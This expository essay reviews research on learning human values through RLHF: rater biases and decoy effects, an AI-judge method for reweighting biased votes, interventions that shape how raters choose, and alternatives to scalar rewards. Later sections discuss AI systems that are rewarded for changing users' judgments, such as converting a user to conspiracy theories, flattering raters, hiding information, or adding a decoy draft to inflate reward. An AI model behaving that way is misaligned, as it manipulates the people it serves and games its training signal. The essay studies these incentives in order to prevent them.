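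A system also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues her values from one who holds the opposite values and always acts against them, because the second explanation only adds two minus signs, one to her values and one to how she acts on them.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than the silly ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the realistic explanation is longer, and they call this a conjecture. The rest of their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

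The possible harm is large because, whatever a system does, some set of values that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### What a few assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a system can learn values from enough data and a few of the assumptions that people share. People must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, because they routinely work out what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree about it.

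One approach is to give people tasks with known goals, learn what errors they make, and assume that they make similar errors elsewhere. That assumption is explicit but could be false. Researchers can test it by checking whether the errors people make on one task with a known goal also appear on another.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a broader assumption called resource rationality: people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort. This rules out a rater who always picks what she values less, and it justifies giving more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of one version of this idea, which treats biases as optimal in the environment where humans evolved. They say this version would be extremely hard to apply and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

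Asking people about their mistakes adds useful data but doesn't settle the question. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, and that some changed their minds after reading an argument.

Two modest assumptions help decide which votes on the chatbot answers above to trust. First, an answer's value to a user who will read it alone doesn't depend on the answers a rater saw beside it. If so, the decoy and the painkiller warning both changed the rater's judgment without changing the value of the answers. Second, people judge better when they have more accurate information. That gives a reason to trust the vote after the warning, but no reason to trust the vote beside the decoy.

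### Correcting the votes

In May 2026 Horter and colleagues proposed a way to correct votes automatically. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then gives that vote its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a vote with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05.

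This method can undo a biased majority because β depends on which answer the rater chose. Lowering β for every vote can't do this. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses an unbiased answer. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer is 1.1 points ahead. If the biased votes have a β of 0.05 and the unbiased vote has a β of 0.95, the unbiased answer is about 2.6 points ahead.

This is a weighting scheme, not a theory of how people choose. At the 2.6-point gap, the formula gives a 92% chance of choosing the unbiased answer and a 47% chance of choosing the biased one, which add up to 139%.

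Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions that tend to trigger biases. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They paired the most rational answer to each question with the most biased one. They simulated the votes rather than using human raters, usually with three votes for the biased answer to every one for the rational answer.

Before this training, the language model gave the rational answer 42.4% of the time. Training on the simulated votes changed that figure as follows:

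| Biased votes per rational vote | Fixed β | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method improved a second language model from 45.8% to 60.0%, with no significant loss on a test of general truthfulness. On the smaller collection, the method again did much better than a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but that difference was not significant because the test had only 21 questions.

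The results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved on fixed-β training by more than 80 points. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

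These gains are impressive, but every question had an answer that the researchers could call rational, so a developer could have trained on those answers directly. Most requests to a chatbot have no such answer. If a rater prefers a warm reply to a brisk one, an AI judge might classify her preference as a bias towards flattery, while she might say she values kindness.

Correcting bias requires deciding what counts as bias. In these experiments, the makers of the questions defined the rational answers, the AI judge applied its own standard of bias, and the researchers set k and θ to separate rational from biased answers as well as possible. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people are less rational.

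That is a fair defence for the Linda problem, but less so for decoys, where psychologists still dispute when the effect occurs. The method is also more intrusive than Bernheim and Rangel's refinements, which set aside choices because of the conditions in which people made them, whereas Horter and colleagues reduce a vote's weight because of what the rater chose. This keeps the votes of raters who got a tricky question right, which would be lost if every vote on it were ignored, but it also means that two people who answer under identical conditions can have very different influence. A developer who used the method could at least publish the list of biases and ask some of the affected raters whether they stand by their votes.

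### Preventing the problem at the source

Some context effects are easy to avoid. A developer worried about decoys can show two answers at a time, and one worried about position can randomise the order.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues go further and try to make people choose in the way the training method assumes. People compared short clips from a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The team used the two models of choice that Knox and colleagues had compared, in which people either add up the points in each clip or judge how far it falls short of the best available driving.

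The team tried displaying the relevant total beside each clip, training people to calculate it, or changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to add up points. The other asked which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to judge the shortfall.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards judging the shortfall |
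|---|---|---|---|
| Display the total | 39–43 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Train people | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Train people, then use a new game | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | No meaningful difference |
| Change the question | 9 | Small (p < .05) | Small, not significant |

The first intervention is impractical outside an experiment, because the developer would have to know the values that the votes are supposed to reveal. Training is practical but tiring. People who learned to calculate the shortfall and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up points.

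Changing the question is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the only significant shift in people's answers was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

In most of the comparisons, reward functions learned from the adjusted votes led to near-optimal driving more often. In one clear exception, training people to add up points made their votes fit that model better, but the learned driving was worse than with untrained people's votes.

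Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. The claim is easy to accept in this game, because the researchers told participants what each coin and move was worth. Nobody can tell raters of chatbot answers what each quality of an answer is worth in the same way. If a developer trains them to put accuracy before tone, their votes will become more consistent, but it may be impossible to tell whether they are expressing their own values more clearly or adopting the developer's.

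The team also suggests deliberately collecting votes under several models, because each provides useful information. A system can learn from summed rewards that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgments of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### What raters believe about the system

A rater's vote can also depend on what she thinks the AI will do with it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one of faster driving that would be dangerous if the car executed it badly and one of slower, safer driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

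After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people in each group. People who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = .015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the pair than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect may differ for less certain judgments.

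This context effect is probably reasonable. A short route along a cliff is better than a longer route only if the car drives perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with an agent on a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half of the time, labels made as if it had perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels that accounted for the right amount of error. When the agent had perfect control, labels made as if it moved at random half of the time cut the return from 7.92 to 3.47.

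An accurate belief about the system's abilities did not always help. When the system moved at random a tenth of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did best. Still, the sensible response to a false belief here is to tell raters what the system can do or show them its latest behaviour, because correcting their votes afterwards would discard a legitimate concern about safety.

In 2024 Lauren Treiman and colleagues found that people in a bargaining game rejected unfair offers more often when they believed their choices would train an AI, even though each rejection cost them money. They seem to have based their choices on how they wanted the AI to behave as well as on what they wanted for themselves.

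### Rewarding a system for judgments it can shift

Developers may try to change people's judgments, but training can also give the AI a reason to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him one gives a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives a reward of 100. The total after three showings is 100, compared with 0 for never showing him any. A system that maximises Bob's reported satisfaction over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

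In standard RLHF, raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to counting only a person's final opinion, which rewards a system for changing that opinion even if it acts only once. They suggest that this incentive helps explain why RLHF can teach models to flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information. Replacing the reward model with a preference function doesn't remove the incentive, because persuasive answers also win comparisons.

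Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count, and found problems with all of them.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores their earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views, and can still reward changing people |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Gives up on improving on that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
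| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| One privileged version of the person | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every possible version, if all prefer the result to inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

A system that serves someone's original wishes can still have a reason to change them, as in the third row. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Serving his original ambition would mean making him a poet, after which he would no longer want to be one.

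The last row resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Both act only where every judgment agrees, and both give little guidance when judgments conflict.

In a model of context effects, a decoy can raise another answer's utility without improving that answer. If a chatbot offered several drafts and training rewarded it for how highly people valued the one they picked, it could get a higher reward by including a bad draft. This incentive is a strong reason not to use a context model directly as a training target. The model can help a developer estimate what raters would have chosen without the decoy, but the developer should remove the decoy's contribution before using the scores for training.

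### Changing what the system aims at

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that developers should stop treating preferences as the basic target. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would endorse in a new situation. People may also have no ranking for some options. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom might prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. Giving each option a single score cannot represent that.

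The paper proposes that developers align each system with standards suited to its role, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Raters would then judge whether an answer meets a standard instead of saying which answer they like. This would make some context effects easier to classify. An answer's accuracy doesn't depend on what else is on the screen, so a decoy that changes an accuracy rating has caused an error.

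However, changing the target would not make the judgments stable. The people who labelled tweets for hate speech applied a fairly specific standard, and the order of the questions still affected their answers.

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and want developers to govern how they do so. Their proposal sets five limits on a system that tries to improve someone's well-being:

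- It should not create lasting conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper commitments.
- The person should endorse the result when they look back.
- It should not change their preferences too much or too quickly, compared with a suitable baseline.
- It should not make them more wrong about facts that affect their preferences.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

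The baseline can vary. For an educational system, it could be the influence of a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran criticise the requirement that every version of a person approve, because in practice following it would usually mean doing nothing.

The second limit is weak on its own, since Bob would look back on his conversion with approval. The fourth would help, because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate, but no similar test applies when a system changes someone's taste in music or their ambitions. Kanwal and Tran present a mathematical sketch without experiments, and they acknowledge that the limits reflect moral choices and are not the only reasonable ones. A developer would also need ways to measure preferences that no one observes directly.

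### The case for keeping a single score

Defenders of scalar rewards, which give each answer one number, can accept much of this and still keep their method. A score takes little compute to calculate and is easy for a developer to inspect. Training has a fixed target, so it avoids the cycling that can occur in simple forms of Nash learning. Scores also predicted Chatbot Arena votes almost as well as more flexible models did.

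*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concedes that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A full list of someone's comparisons could represent any pattern of preferences, but it would be enormous and give little guidance about new choices. The paper also objects that simple reward functions can't express wishes that extend over time, such as keeping a promise. This objection is weaker for a chatbot whose reward model reads the whole conversation before scoring a reply.

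A single score also has the moral advantage that a system trained on it can't gain by adding a decoy, because an answer's score doesn't rise when a worse answer is placed beside it. This makes the score a useful training target for a developer who thinks decoy effects are errors, even though it also makes the score a less accurate description of how people choose.

A decoy can still affect the score through the votes, and developers can't tell from the scores alone how much of an answer's lead came from the way the answers were presented. Developers who want to keep a single score therefore have the most to gain from collecting votes carefully, which includes recording what each rater saw and in what order.
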